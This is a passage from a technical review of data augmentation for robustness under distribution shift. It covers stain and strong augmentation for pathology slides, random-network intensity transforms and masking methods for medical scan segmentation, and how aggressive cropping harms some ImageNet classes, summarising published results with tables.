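Even with stain jitter, accuracy was 6.2 points lower at the fifth hospital than at the familiar ones. Differences in cancer stage, the scanner, stains outside the jitter's range or the small number of slides could each explain some of this gap, and the experiment does not separate them.

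Stain colour is also partly informative. Tumour nuclei are often large, dark and crowded, so a patch with a lot of haematoxylin may be more likely to contain tumour at any hospital. The misleading part is how strongly the laboratory stains its slides overall. Stain jitter applies the same factors to the whole patch, so dark nuclei stay darker than their surroundings, but a very large budget could hide how dark they originally were.

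### StrongAugment: wide ranges and no special target

Stain jitter works well and targets the known difference between hospitals. *Augment like there's no tomorrow* (Pohjonen, Stürenberg and colleagues, 2022) reports better results with a broad set of transforms not aimed at that difference. Its method, StrongAugment, applies two to five random transforms to each image in sequence. These include changes to brightness, contrast, hue, saturation, sharpness and single colour channels, as well as blur and rotation. The brightness factor ranges from 0.1 to 1.9, and another transform can remove colour altogether. The researchers made the ranges as wide as possible and trained no networks while choosing them, so they could not fit the ranges to a particular dataset.

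They compared it with RandAugment, the similar TrivialAugment, and RandAugment-HE, a version for tissue slides that adds shifts in the haematoxylin and eosin colours. The main training set came from 30 prostate cancer patients in Helsinki. They measured AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random cancerous image higher than a random benign one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

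One test applied 15 transforms of increasing strength to the images of a Dutch dataset. All four augmentation schemes did about equally well on the original images, but only StrongAugment still did well under strong changes. Since its training included most of these transforms, this mainly shows robustness to modelled shifts. It was also robust to added noise, embossing and JPEG compression, which its training did not include.

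Training on a shift did not always make a model robust to it. TrivialAugment includes a slightly wider range of brightness than StrongAugment, but its AUROC was 0.461 lower than StrongAugment's when the test images were twice as bright. StrongAugment also did better than RandAugment-HE when the amounts of haematoxylin and eosin changed, even though RandAugment-HE is designed for that shift. Pohjonen and colleagues suspect that StrongAugment did better because it applies more transforms per image and uses wider ranges.

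Slides from other institutions are better evidence. Networks trained on the Helsinki slides with RandAugment or RandAugment-HE did about as well on several other datasets as those trained with StrongAugment. On slides from Vancouver, however, their AUROC fell to between 0.6 and 0.7, while the StrongAugment networks avoided this drop. A model that does well on slides from several hospitals can therefore still do badly on slides from another.

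The last test used new tissue from three patients. Four laboratories stained sections of it on three types of glass, and two scanners recorded them, which gave 72 images. The table counts the images on which StrongAugment's AUROC was higher by at least 0.03:

| Compared with | StrongAugment better by at least 0.03 |
|---|---|
| RandAugment | 24 of 72 |
| RandAugment-HE | 10 of 72 |
| TrivialAugment | 28 of 72 |

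It was worse by that much in only one case. The difference from the stain-specific scheme was therefore under 0.03 for at least 61 of the 72 images. StrongAugment's advantage comes more from avoiding occasional large failures than from doing better on a typical slide.

### Why both approaches can work

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because StrongAugment makes many of the same changes as stain jitter. One of its transforms, gamma, raises every pixel value to a power g. Since −log(x^g) = g · (−log x), this multiplies the amounts of all dyes by g. Its red, green and blue transforms multiply whole colour channels, which is also the effect of adding a constant to the amount of a dye. StrongAugment's ranges are also far wider, with g running from 0.1 to 1.9, while the factors in stain jitter stay between 0.9 and 1.1 even at the larger budget.

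In the scheme of Gao and colleagues, StrongAugment falls between generic and fully domain-invariant augmentation, because it randomises stain colour, sharpness and other misleading features, but most of its transforms leave the arrangement of cells visible. It may work for the same reason as stain jitter while also covering differences between scanners that stain jitter does not cover. This would explain why its lead over RandAugment-HE is smaller than its lead over RandAugment, since RandAugment-HE already covers part of the stain variation.

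The tests also differ. In the 72-image test, all the tissue came from the same three patients, so only the laboratory, glass and scanner changed. This favours a scheme that covers many technical changes, and would hardly show whether the scheme had damaged features linked to cancer stage. RandAugment-HE also ran with settings from an earlier study, so the comparison does not separate the effect of targeting the stain from that of using stronger transforms. Pohjonen and colleagues did not test StrongAugment on Camelyon17, where a direct comparison with stain jitter would be most informative.

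Other results on Camelyon17-WILDS suggest that targeting matters less than the 15-point lead over RandAugment implies. *Consistency Regularization for Domain Generalization with Logit Attribution Matching* (2023) reports 84.3% for RandAugment at the fifth hospital, rather than 75.3%, with the same type of network. Its values for stain jitter and for no augmentation match those of Gao and colleagues, so stain jitter's lead shrinks to 6.2 points. The paper then adds a penalty for differences between an image and its altered copy in how much each internal feature contributes to the correct answer's score. This raises RandAugment to 89.0% and stain jitter to 93.5%, so how a model uses the altered copies can matter almost as much as which transform produced them.

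A colour transform can do well without modelling the dyes. Doerrich, Di Salvo and colleagues (2026), in *Stylizing ViT*, compared several conventional augmentations on Camelyon17-WILDS and found that colour jitter worked best, with 90.2%. Stain jitter scored almost the same in Gao and colleagues' experiment, although Doerrich and colleagues trained for longer and on enlarged images. Wiles and colleagues, however, found that random colour changes reduced accuracy on tissue slides. The benefit evidently depends on the strength of the changes or on other training choices, but these comparisons do not show which.

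### Borrowing the look of real slides

Several newer methods apply the appearance of one real image to another, without needing a formula for the stain. Doerrich and colleagues train a network to combine the tissue structure of one patch with the style of a second. When they restyled about a third of the training images, in addition to the colour jitter, accuracy at the fifth hospital rose from 90.2% to 95.7%. An older style-transfer method, SANet, reached 95.6% in the same test, so the gain does not depend on their network.

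The choice of network mattered much more in a harder test, in which models trained on breast tissue stained with haematoxylin and eosin had to classify colorectal tissue with a different kind of stain. The new method raised accuracy from 76.1% to 89.1%, but all five older methods lowered it, and SANet reduced it to 58.8%. Doerrich and colleagues report that older methods either fail to transfer the style reliably or distort the anatomy. No method gave a consistent gain on photographs of skin disease, where models trained on lighter skin had to classify images of darker skin.

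Restyling can also help after training. Doerrich and colleagues took a model trained without augmentation and gave each test patch the style of a random training patch before classifying it. Accuracy rose from 59.6% to 77.4%, but this is an average of only three runs with a large spread, and it is well below the accuracy reached with colour jitter during training.

*Physics-Grounded Adversarial Stain Augmentation with Calibrated Coverage Guarantees* (Hong, 2026) returns to an explicit model of the dyes but trains on harmful stain changes within a limit estimated from several hospitals.

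Some methods use unlabelled images from the new hospital. In *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) split each image into wave patterns and mix the strengths of the waves between two images. They keep the positions of the waves from the original image, which preserves most of its structure, and then blend in some of the second image's pixels. The method reached 96.3% on Camelyon17, compared with 91.4% for the same pretraining and fine-tuning without this augmentation. Mixing the wave strengths alone gave 95.3%, but blending the pixels alone gave 69.8%, probably because it superimposes the cells of the two images.

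*Semi-Supervised Domain Adaptation with Latent Diffusion for Pathology Image Classification* (2026) uses a generative model to produce tissue images that look like the target hospital's slides. Adding stain augmentation improved the results further, because it covers a wider range of colours than the generated images. A hospital that can supply unlabelled slides before installation could use either method. But their scores are not comparable with those of stain jitter or StrongAugment, which have to work at a hospital whose slides were unavailable during training.

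## Segmenting medical scans from new sites and modalities

Segmentation means giving a label, such as "liver" or "background", to every pixel of an image or every voxel (the three-dimensional equivalent) of a scan. The usual measure of success is the Dice score. If A is the set of voxels that the model marks as liver and B the set that an expert marks,

Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|).

If both mark 1,000 voxels and agree on 800 of them, the score is 0.8, or 80 on the 0–100 scale used below. Correctly labelled background doesn't count, so a model cannot score well by leaving a small organ unmarked.

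Scans can change more drastically than tissue slides. Two hospitals may run the same kind of MRI machine with different settings, but a model may also have to move from CT, which uses X-rays, to MRI, which uses magnetic fields and radio waves. A tissue that is brighter than its neighbour in CT can be darker in MRI, and the order can also reverse between two MRI sequences (different programmes of radio pulses). Ordinary brightness and contrast transforms keep brighter tissue brighter, so they don't model this reversal at any severity.

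### Random networks as transforms

Ouyang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Causality-inspired Single-source Domain Generalization for Medical Image Segmentation*, proposed a transform that can reverse the order. Global intensity non-linear augmentation, or GIN, passes each training image through a small convolutional network with random weights:

1. Draw the network's weights W from a normal distribution.
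2. Pass the image x through four convolutional layers, with a simple non-linear function between them. The output g_W(x) has the same size as x.
3. Blend the output with the original, m = α · g_W(x) + (1 − α) · x, where α is a random number between 0 and 1.
4. Rescale m so that its overall magnitude (the root of the sum of its squared values) equals that of x.

Suppose one draw of weights turns an intensity x into 1 − x, and α is 0.8. Before the rescaling, a bright pixel of 0.9 becomes 0.26 and a dark pixel of 0.2 becomes 0.68. The outlines don't move, so the expert's labels still apply.

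*Federated Learning for Cross-Modality Medical Image Segmentation via Augmentation-Driven Generalization* (2026) describes how GIN resamples its network's weights at every call during training instead of optimising them. The weights W are therefore parameters in the same sense as the θ of the brightness transform, but there are far more of them, and here θ = (W, α). For a two-dimensional greyscale image, a network with two channels in each hidden layer and filters of 3 by 3 pixels already has 108 weights. *Semantic-aware Random Convolution and Source Matching for Domain Generalization* (2025) uses a later variant in which each layer's filter is randomly either one or three voxels wide. If the width is one in every layer, the transform depends only on a voxel's own intensity, while wider filters also change texture.

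Severity is harder to define here than for brightness. At α = 0 the image is unchanged, but at α = 0.8 the change may be slight or extreme, depending on W. Ouyang and colleagues controlled the strength indirectly through the number of layers. When they trained on abdominal CT and tested on MRI, the average Dice score was 84.3 with two layers, 86.0 with four, 85.7 with eight and 79.2 with sixteen. They had expected a very deep random network to produce unrealistically aggressive changes.

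GIN applies the same function everywhere in the image, so two organs that look identical in CT still look identical after it, although they may differ in MRI. Ouyang and colleagues worry that a model will use such a resemblance as a clue, for example by locating an organ through the look of the tissue behind it. Their second step, interventional pseudo-correlation augmentation (IPA), breaks this link by mixing two GIN versions of the image in proportions that vary from place to place:

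T(x) = b · g₁(x) + (1 − b) · g₂(x).

Here g₁ and g₂ are complete GIN transforms, drawn separately, and b is a random map with values between 0 and 1 that vary smoothly to avoid creating false edges. If two organs share an intensity that g₁ turns into 0.3 and g₂ into 0.8, the organ where b is 0.9 ends up at 0.35 and the one where b is 0.2 ends up at 0.70. Training also uses a second copy of the scan with b and 1 − b swapped, and penalises the model for labelling the two copies differently.

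In their own tests, Ouyang and colleagues trained on a single source and measured Dice on another:

| Shift | ERM | GIN | GIN with IPA | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdomen, CT to MRI | 77.3 | 86.0 | 86.3 | 90.9 |
| Heart, one MRI sequence to another | 76.0 | 83.8 | 85.0 | 88.2 |
| Prostate MRI, one centre to five others | 56.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 | 86.2 |

ERM here already included changes to geometry, brightness, contrast and noise. The method lowered scores by about two points on further CT scans from the training source and by about one point on prostate scans. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to the method suppressing information specific to that source.

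### The same transform under six shifts

*Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (Diaz, Golland and colleagues, 2026) tested these methods against a stronger baseline and on a wider range of shifts. The baseline, ERM, trained a three-dimensional U-Net (the standard segmentation network) with simulated low resolution, noise, uneven brightness across the scan (a bias field), contrast changes, blurring, sharpening and geometric distortion, each applied with a probability of 0.33. It also used flips and quarter turns, except where left and right matter. GIN, IPA and the paper's own method, MaskGen, used all these augmentations in addition to their own. The table gives Dice scores with standard errors in brackets.

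| Dataset and shift | ERM | GIN | GIN with IPA | MaskGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate: new site | 83.0 (0.7) | 82.1 (0.8) | 84.1 (0.6) | 84.7 (0.5) |
| AMOS, abdominal organs: CT to MRI | 57.4 (1.7) | 65.1 (0.7) | 66.5 (0.8) | 67.5 (0.9) |
| CoW, brain arteries: CT to MRI | 24.6 (1.5) | 17.9 (1.5) | 37.6 (1.9) | 47.8 (1.3) |
| BraTS, brain tumours: new MRI sequence | 38.9 (1.8) | 29.9 (1.6) | 44.7 (1.6) | 46.2 (1.6) |
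| PanDG, abdomen: new MRI phase and sites | 25.3 (2.5) | 41.1 (1.8) | 50.3 (1.4) | 46.0 (1.9) |
| HVSMR, heart: more severe disease | 63.6 (3.0) | 64.1 (3.0) | 64.7 (2.6) | 65.8 (3.4) |

When the site changed, GIN lost 0.9 points and GIN with IPA gained 1.1, and neither difference is large compared with the standard errors. In 2021 the same two methods gained 8.5 and 13.8 points on prostate scans. The baseline had much less room for improvement this time. Its augmentation already covered contrast, noise, resolution and bias fields, which probably account for much of what differs between MRI machines. It also trained on 49 scans, more than any of the six centres supplied in the 2021 test. Another transform therefore adds little coverage but still reduces performance on familiar images.

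The shift from CT to MRI on AMOS is different because the contrast between organs can reverse. GIN often reverses contrast, which none of the baseline's transforms does, and it gained 7.7 points. A liver also keeps roughly the same shape and position whatever its brightness. This fits GIN's premise that appearance is not a cause of the correct segmentation, so changing it should not alter the relevant anatomy. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) states this premise as a principle.

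Brain tumours fit the premise badly. A tumour can lie almost anywhere and take almost any shape, so much of the evidence for it is its contrast with the surrounding tissue. GIN can destroy that contrast, because a random network may give two different intensities the same value. If the output rises with intensity up to 0.5 and falls symmetrically above it, tissue at 0.3 and tumour at 0.7 become equally bright. The label then marks a tumour that the image no longer shows, so the transform is no longer label-preserving. If a liver lost its contrast in this way, the neighbouring organs would still indicate where it is. On BraTS, where the models were trained on three MRI sequences and tested on a fourth, GIN scored 9.0 points below ERM.

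This explanation goes beyond what Diaz and colleagues tested, but the two CT-to-MRI shifts also suggest that the type of shift matters less than what the label depends on. GIN raised scores by 7.7 points on abdominal organs but lowered them by 6.7 on brain arteries. With four layers of three-voxel filters, each output voxel depends on a region nine voxels wide, or 2.7 mm within a slice at the resolution used for the arteries. That is wide enough to blur a thin vessel into its surroundings but has little effect on a liver.

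Adding IPA turned both losses into gains. Mixing may protect contrast, since a boundary that one random network erases often survives in the other. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of mixing, because IPA also came with the consistency penalty and three times as many images per training step. Diaz and colleagues also had to write their own implementation because no public code existed. In the 2021 experiments, IPA added only 0.3 points on the abdomen and 1.2 on the heart. GIN was unstable and some runs diverged, so Diaz and colleagues trained both versions three times and kept the run with the best validation score. The standard errors therefore do not reflect the variation between runs.

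On HVSMR, the models were trained on mild and moderate heart disease and tested on severe cases. GIN gained half a point and GIN with IPA about one, both well within the standard errors. A severely diseased heart has a different shape, which changing the intensity cannot reproduce, and Ouyang and colleagues explicitly assume that anatomy stays the same between source and target.

### A ceiling for invariant features

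If intensity is unreliable, a model could use only features that stay the same across scanners. Diaz and colleagues argue that this limits performance. They divide the information in a scan into stable features X_s and unstable features X_u, which in practice are the raw intensities. Y is the correct label and E the environment, meaning the site, scanner or modality. They assume that:

- once X_s is known, the environment tells nothing more about Y;
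- the relation between X_u and Y does depend on the environment;
- in every environment, X_u carries information about Y that X_s lacks;
- X_s carries some information about Y.

Let H(Y | X_s) be the uncertainty about the label that remains for someone who knows the stable features. By the first assumption it is the same everywhere. In environment e, the uncertainty that remains with both kinds of feature is

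H_e(Y | X_s, X_u) = H(Y | X_s) − I_e(Y; X_u | X_s),

where the last term is the additional information in X_u. The third assumption makes this term positive, so the best predictor with both sources always beats the best predictor with stable features alone. The linear model of Gao and colleagues, in which discarding useful features that vary between hospitals had a fixed cost, led to a similar conclusion.

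However, the proposition compares the best predictors for each environment, and the best way to use X_u may differ between environments. Suppose half the voxels with certain stable features are tumour, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. At hospital A, 90% of these tumour voxels are bright and 90% of the healthy ones are dark, so intensity reduces the uncertainty to 0.47 bits. At hospital B the relation is reversed, and intensity still reduces the uncertainty to 0.47 bits for someone who knows about the reversal. But a model that learned A's rule is wrong about 90% of these voxels at B, while one that ignores intensity is wrong about 50%. Diaz and colleagues' conclusion that adding X_u improves performance in any given environment therefore does not follow for a model whose weights stay fixed after training, such as MaskGen.

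MaskGen takes its stable features from anatomix, a foundation model trained entirely on synthetic volumes, whose outputs change little between modalities. The segmentation network receives both the original scan and these features. It tends to rely on the scan, because raw intensities work so well on the training source. Diaz and colleagues hide each input channel at random during training, so that the network must often work without the scan. They prove that a fully trained network cannot ignore the stable features, provided that learning from these features alone does not conflict with learning from both sources and cannot get stuck at a poor solution. The proof assumes that the mask hides either the scan or all the stable features, but in practice it hides individual channels. The proof also does not limit how much the network can still rely on intensity.

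The experiments support the combination better than the theory does. On validation scans, networks using both sources without masking beat networks using stable features alone on only three of the six datasets. With the best masking rate, the combination won on all six, by 0.5 to 5.9 points.

On the test scans, MaskGen beat ERM on every dataset, though by only 1.7 points when the shift was a change of site. Its lead over GIN with IPA was between 0.6 and 1.5 points on four datasets, too small to distinguish clearly from zero given the standard errors. It led GIN with IPA by 10.2 points on brain arteries and trailed it by 4.3 on PanDG. MaskGen's advantage was much larger with only five training patients. On AMOS it scored 53.4, against 37.8 for GIN with IPA and 5.4 for ERM, and on the prostate scans it scored 64.2, against 27.9 and 27.8. MaskGen lengthened training by 26% over ERM, compared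 with 450% for GIN with IPA.

Some of these scores may be optimistic because Diaz and colleagues used labelled validation scans to choose the masking rate and the main settings of the rival methods. MaskGen's validation and test scores on AMOS are almost the same (67.4 and 67.5), which suggests that the validation scans also came from the new modality. A hospital facing an unknown shift has no such scans to tune on. With a fixed masking rate of 50%, MaskGen scored 66.8 on AMOS and 44.8 on BraTS, about the same as the tuned version of GIN with IPA.

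### Blended scans and added waves

GIN is designed to imitate a change of scanner, but *Data-Agnostic Augmentations for Unknown Variations* (Vaish, Meister and colleagues, 2025) tested two augmentations for MRI that are not designed to look realistic. MixUp blends two training scans, λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂, and blends their labels in the same proportions, so a voxel that is heart muscle in the first scan and background in the second gets the label "heart muscle with probability λ". Auxiliary Fourier Augmentation (AFA) breaks an image down into waves, strengthens one randomly chosen wave by a random amount and reassembles the image, which adds a pattern of stripes. The labels don't change, and the network trains on the striped and unstriped versions together.

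Vaish and colleagues added both to nnU-Net, a widely used segmentation system whose default training includes eight augmentations, such as rotation, noise, blur and contrast changes. They trained one set of models on 100 heart scans from a hospital in Dijon and another on 139 prostate scans. They first tested the models on held-out scans from the same datasets, altered with 14 corruptions at five severities, which they set with advice from experienced MRI technicians. They then tested them on unaltered scans from other datasets, 268 of the heart from several centres (M&Ms) and 141 of the prostate (ProstateX). The table gives Dice scores on the 0–100 scale.

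| Training | Heart, original | Heart, corrupted | Heart, M&Ms | Prostate, original | Prostate, corrupted | Prostate, ProstateX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default augmentation | 92.5 | 80.1 | 87.0 | 82.5 | 73.0 | 70.5 |
| With MixUp | 92.4 | 84.2 | 88.0 | 83.2 | 75.8 | 73.7 |
| With AFA | 92.0 | 85.0 | 87.4 | 82.6 | 76.0 | 71.8 |
| With both | 92.1 | 86.2 | 88.0 | 82.9 | 77.0 | 73.2 |

The combination gained 6.1 and 4.0 points on corrupted scans, but only 1.0 and 2.7 on scans from other datasets. The small gain on M&Ms still closed most of the gap to a model trained on M&Ms, which scored 88.2. The 95th-percentile distance between the predicted and true boundaries also fell from 8.0 to 5.7 mm. MixUp alone did as well as the combination on M&Ms and slightly better on ProstateX, so the stripes helped mainly with artificial corruptions.

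Vaish and colleagues note that nnU-Net's default transforms overlap with several of the 14 corruptions, including rotation, scaling and contrast. AFA resembles another, spike noise, though nobody designed it to. An MRI machine records the strengths of waves and computes the image from them. Spike noise occurs when a burst of radio interference corrupts one recorded value, which leaves stripes across the image. By the account of Mintun and colleagues, a gain on spike noise is expected because AFA happens to produce a near copy of it. But on the heart scans robustness improved under all the corruptions, including ones that look nothing like stripes, such as bias fields, so similarity explains at most part of the improvement.

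Vaish and colleagues suggest that the augmentations change how the network represents tissue. In the network's last layer, AFA separated the voxels of different classes more clearly and MixUp made each class more compact. Models that ranked higher on a combined measure of these properties were generally more robust, but this is a correlation across a few training schemes. MixUp's benefit also depended on the rest of the training. Without nnU-Net's default augmentation, MixUp slightly lowered the score on corrupted prostate scans, from 70.5 to 69.6. In the comparison by Diaz and colleagues, MixUp scored 4.1 points above the strongly augmented baseline on AMOS but half a point below it on the prostate scans from new sites.

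A wide gap remains on ProstateX, where a model trained on that dataset scored 82.6 and the best augmented model trained on data from elsewhere scored 73.7. Vaish and colleagues attribute the difficulty to variation between patients, such as the sharper boundaries between prostate zones in younger men, and doubt that any augmentation can supply such differences without prior knowledge of them.

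## When severity changes the label: cropping and human tolerance

A random network can hide a brain tumour in an image without changing the image's label. Simpler transforms have the same fault when they are strong enough, including random cropping, which is standard in training image classifiers. The software cuts a random rectangle out of a photograph and enlarges it to the usual input size, so that the network learns to recognise objects at different sizes and from their parts. In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) studied how smaller crops affect individual classes.

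### How much of the picture a crop keeps

The parameter s is the smallest share of the image's area that a crop may keep. For each training image, the software draws a share uniformly between s and 100%, picks a width-to-height ratio between 3/4 and 4/3, and places the crop at random. At s = 100% the image is only resized. The usual setting is s = 8%, which is a severity budget of 92% if severity means the share cut away.

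A crop covering 8% of an image's area often misses the centre. If the image is a square with sides of length 1, a square crop of that area has sides of √0.08, or about 0.283. Its left edge can lie anywhere between 0 and 0.717, but the crop spans the centre horizontally only if that edge lies between 0.217 and 0.5. The probability is 0.283/0.717, or about 0.39. The same holds vertically, so the crop contains the centre with a probability of (0.283/0.717)², or about 16%.

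Crops this small are rare. Any square crop that keeps at least a quarter of the image's area contains its central point, and when crop areas range from 8% to 100%, only about 9% of square crops miss that point. Whether a miss matters depends on the object. A small piece of a strawberry field still shows strawberries, but a small piece of a car may show only a wheel, and ImageNet has a separate class for wheels.

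In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) showed cropped photographs to six pretrained networks to find the point at which a crop loses its label. On average, accuracy held up until the crops kept less than about 30% of the image. For some classes the networks still recognised crops of 8%, while for others accuracy began to fall at around 50%. The same classes were fragile across the networks. These results are indirect evidence about labels, since a network may fail on a crop that a person could name, or recognise one from its background alone.

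### What the average hides

Kirichenko and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with different values of s. The table compares the usual setting with the one that was best for the 50 classes that strong cropping harmed most:

| Smallest crop | All 1,000 classes | 50 most harmed classes | Other 950 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 60% | 74.7% | 59.1% | 75.5% |
| s = 8% | 76.8% | 53.9% | 78.0% |

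Strong cropping raises average accuracy by 2.1 points but lowers accuracy on the 50 classes by 5.2 points. For "barn spider", accuracy falls from 63% at s = 70% to 47% at s = 8%. Balestriero and colleagues had earlier reported a fall from 68% to 46% for the same class, using a different baseline. In their per-class tests at 95% confidence, cropping failed to raise accuracy for 4.5% of classes with a ResNet-50, 1.0% with a small vision transformer and 0.1% with a small ConvNeXt. The harm therefore affects a minority of classes and varies between networks.

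Part of the accuracy loss comes from the labels. ImageNet gives each photograph a single label, although many photographs show several things or fit several names. Other researchers later had people check which labels fit each validation photograph, so that an answer counts as correct if it matches any fitting label. With these multi-label annotations, the loss for the 50 classes that lost most accuracy on the original labels shrinks from 5 points to 1. For "barn spider" the loss disappears, and the strongest cropping gives the highest accuracy. The number of classes that lose more than 4 points drops from 83 to 37, and none loses more than 11.

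The reduction from 5 points to 1 overstates the role of the labels, because Kirichenko and colleagues picked these 50 classes for their losses on the original labels. The 37 classes that still lose more than 4 points are better evidence of real harm. Their losses may be slightly inflated too, because each loss is the class's best accuracy at any value of s minus its accuracy at 8%, and the best of several results is often partly luck.

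### Why wheels become cars

To explain the remaining losses, Kirichenko and colleagues looked at which wrong answers became more common with stronger cropping. They left out animals, whose labels contain more errors, and sorted the confused pairs of classes by how similar they are in meaning and how often both labels fit the same photograph.

| Type of confusion | Share | Example | Effect of strong cropping |
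|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained | 53% | Frying pan and wok | Crops show parts or settings that both classes share |
| Co-occurring | 21% | Academic gown and mortarboard | A crop may show only the cap but keep the label "academic gown" |
| Ambiguous | 16% | Sunglass and sunglasses | The network shifts its preference between two names for one thing |
| Unrelated | 10% | Bath towel and pillow | Crops show only similar simple visual features |

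Confusing an ambiguous pair is hardly a mistake. The labels "sunglass" and "sunglasses", for example, overlap on 87% of the relevant photographs. Confusions between unrelated classes are the rarest but most worrying, because the original photographs do not overlap and the cropping creates the resemblance. Differences in the number of training images per class can add to the problem. Of the 104 ImageNet classes with fewer training images than the rest, 21% were among the most affected.

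Suppose one kind of close-up of a wheel occurs 30 times in training as a crop from a car photograph and 20 times as a picture from the "wheel" class. A network that minimises cross-entropy will learn to assign "car" a probability of 60% and misclassify real photographs of wheels that look like this, so the crops from the car class reduce accuracy on the wheel class. If ImageNet had no class for wheels, labelling the same crop "car" would be reasonable and perhaps useful. The severity at which a transform stops preserving labels therefore depends on the available labels as well as on the image.

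Balestriero and colleagues prove more generally that if a transform changes the correct label of some images, and the network fits all the altered copies with their old labels, then the network must be wrong about some of those copies. The theorem does not imply errors on unaltered photographs. For the old labels to cause those errors, altered copies of one class have to resemble real photographs of another, as with cars and wheels. Uneven results can also arise without wrong labels. In the same experiments, weight decay, which penalises large weights without altering the images, helped some classes and harmed others.

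### Weakening the right crops

Balestriero and colleagues stopped cropping the classes that suffer, but accuracy in those classes still fell as they cropped the others more strongly. When Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the experiment, accuracy on the 50 harmed classes was 43.0%, almost 11 points lower than with strong cropping everywhere. Balestriero and colleagues suspected that cropping most of the data biases the whole network. The wheel example suggests, more specifically, that accuracy falls because crops from car photographs still carry the wrong label. Cropping could also become a clue to the class. If the wheel class never appears as enlarged fragments in training, the network can learn that such fragments belong to another class, though neither group tested this.

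Kirichenko and colleagues instead weaken the crops in classes that attract wrong answers:

1. They train networks at several values of s and count two kinds of mistake for each class: false positives, where the network gives this label to an image of another class, and false negatives, where it fails to recognise an image of this class.
2. They select the classes whose false positives increase most under strong cropping.
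3. For each selected class, they choose the value of s with the fewest mistakes of both kinds together.
4. They train a new network with these values and keep s = 8% for every other class.

Changing 50 classes in this way raised accuracy on the harmed classes from 53.9% to 56.3%, which recovers almost half of what they had lost to strong cropping. The overall average fell by only 0.1 points. With a small vision transformer, changing only ten classes raised accuracy on the harmed classes from 52.3% to 55.5%. The method needs several full training runs, and the gains may be slightly overstated because the mistakes used to choose s seem to come from the same validation images as the final scores.

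People who download a pretrained network may not be able to make this correction. Balestriero and colleagues froze networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained only a new final layer on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs in 10,000 classes. When pretraining included random crops, accuracy on one class fell from 70% to 30%. That is an extreme case among 10,000, but it shows that a severity budget chosen for one set of labels can reduce accuracy on another.

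### When training on the originals is better

Strong cropping still raised average accuracy on ImageNet. Xu, Noy and colleagues (2020), in *WeMix*, ask when augmentation makes the average worse. They use "bias" for the difference between the augmented data and the original data, and they bound how far a model's loss on the original distribution can exceed the lowest possible loss. For transforms that preserve labels, the bounds are, up to constant factors:

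- L · log(n) / (n · μ²) after training on n original examples;
- δ / μ after training on augmented examples.

The bias δ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and augmented images, which measures how much their distributions differ. L limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change with the weights, and μ describes how steep that slope must be while the loss is above its minimum.

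The bound for original data shrinks as n grows, but the bound for augmented data does not, because additional copies share the same bias. Once δ exceeds roughly L · log(n) / (n · μ), the original data has the better bound. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 original examples makes this threshold 60 times smaller, so a severity that helps with a small dataset could hurt with a large one.

For transforms that change labels, such as MixUp, Xu and colleagues define the bias as the largest distance between a correct label and the label used in training. If each label is a list with a 1 for its class and 0 elsewhere, a single crop that shows only a wheel but is labelled "car" gives the largest possible distance, √2, however rare such crops are. This second analysis assumes that the augmented images have the same distribution as the originals. Cropping fits neither analysis exactly, because it changes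 the images and sometimes the correct label.

The theory compares two upper limits on loss, and a model's actual loss may be far below its limit, so the theory does not prove that heavily augmented models do worse. Like the bound of Bouyahia and colleagues, it also covers only new data from the original source.

Xu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, using mixtures of two, three or ten images. They also tried their remedy, AugDrop, which trains on augmented images first and switches to the originals for the last 10 to 50 of 200 passes through the data.

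| Training images | Accuracy | Accuracy with AugDrop |
|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 77.0% | – |
| Mixtures of two | 78.3% | 80.2% |
| Mixtures of three | 76.6% | 80.2% |
| Mixtures of ten | 60.4% | 76.4% |

Mild mixing helps, but extreme mixing does serious harm, and AugDrop removes most of that harm. The differences were much smaller with random contrast changes and a larger network, where accuracy was 78.1% without augmentation, 77.9% with it and 78.4% with AugDrop. Xu and colleagues tuned when to switch and report the highest test accuracy for the contrast experiment, so AugDrop's half-point gain over augmentation alone may come from selection.

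All the test images came from the same source as the training images. Finishing training on unaltered images fits a model more closely to that source, which could undo some of the robustness to other sources that it had gained from augmentation, but the experiments do not test this.

### Asking people where the limit lies

Accuracy is only indirect evidence that an image has lost its label. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) asked people instead. They wanted to test vision systems for uses such as self-driving cars, and started from the rule that a change that doesn't affect people's judgement should not affect the system's.

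A transform's own parameters are a poor scale for such a limit. Brightening a dark photograph can make its contents clearer, while the same setting can wash out a bright one. Hu and colleagues therefore measure the visual change between an original image x and an altered image x′:

Δᵥ(x, x′) = 1 − VIF(x, x′).

Visual information fidelity (VIF) is an existing measure of image quality. It equals 1 for an altered image as good as the original and approaches 0 as the visual information disappears. Hu and colleagues set Δᵥ to 0 if the change improves the image or is too faint to see according to another measure. A limit on Δᵥ allows different parameters for different images, so a dark photograph may tolerate more brightening than a bright one. The measure suits changes that weaken the image signal or add noise, but not cropping or rotation, because these move the contents of the image.

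In the main experiment, about 2,000 people looked at photographs from ImageNet altered by one of eight transforms: changes to the red, green and blue channels, contrast, defocus blur, brightness, frost, colour jitter, JPEG compression and Gaussian noise. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, and the viewer then chose "car" or "not car". Each transform had 1,000 pairs of original and altered images. Five people judged every image, giving 80,000 answers in total, and nobody saw two versions of the same photograph.

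From these answers, Hu and colleagues estimated two limits for each transform:

1. They sorted the pairs by visual change and divided the scale into equal intervals.
2. They calculated people's accuracy on the altered images in each interval and smoothed the results into a curve.
3. They used a statistical test to find where accuracy drops significantly below accuracy on the originals. This is the limit for correctness.
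4. They did the same for the share of altered images that received the same answer as the original, using the 5% of pairs with the smallest changes as the standard. This is the limit for predictions.

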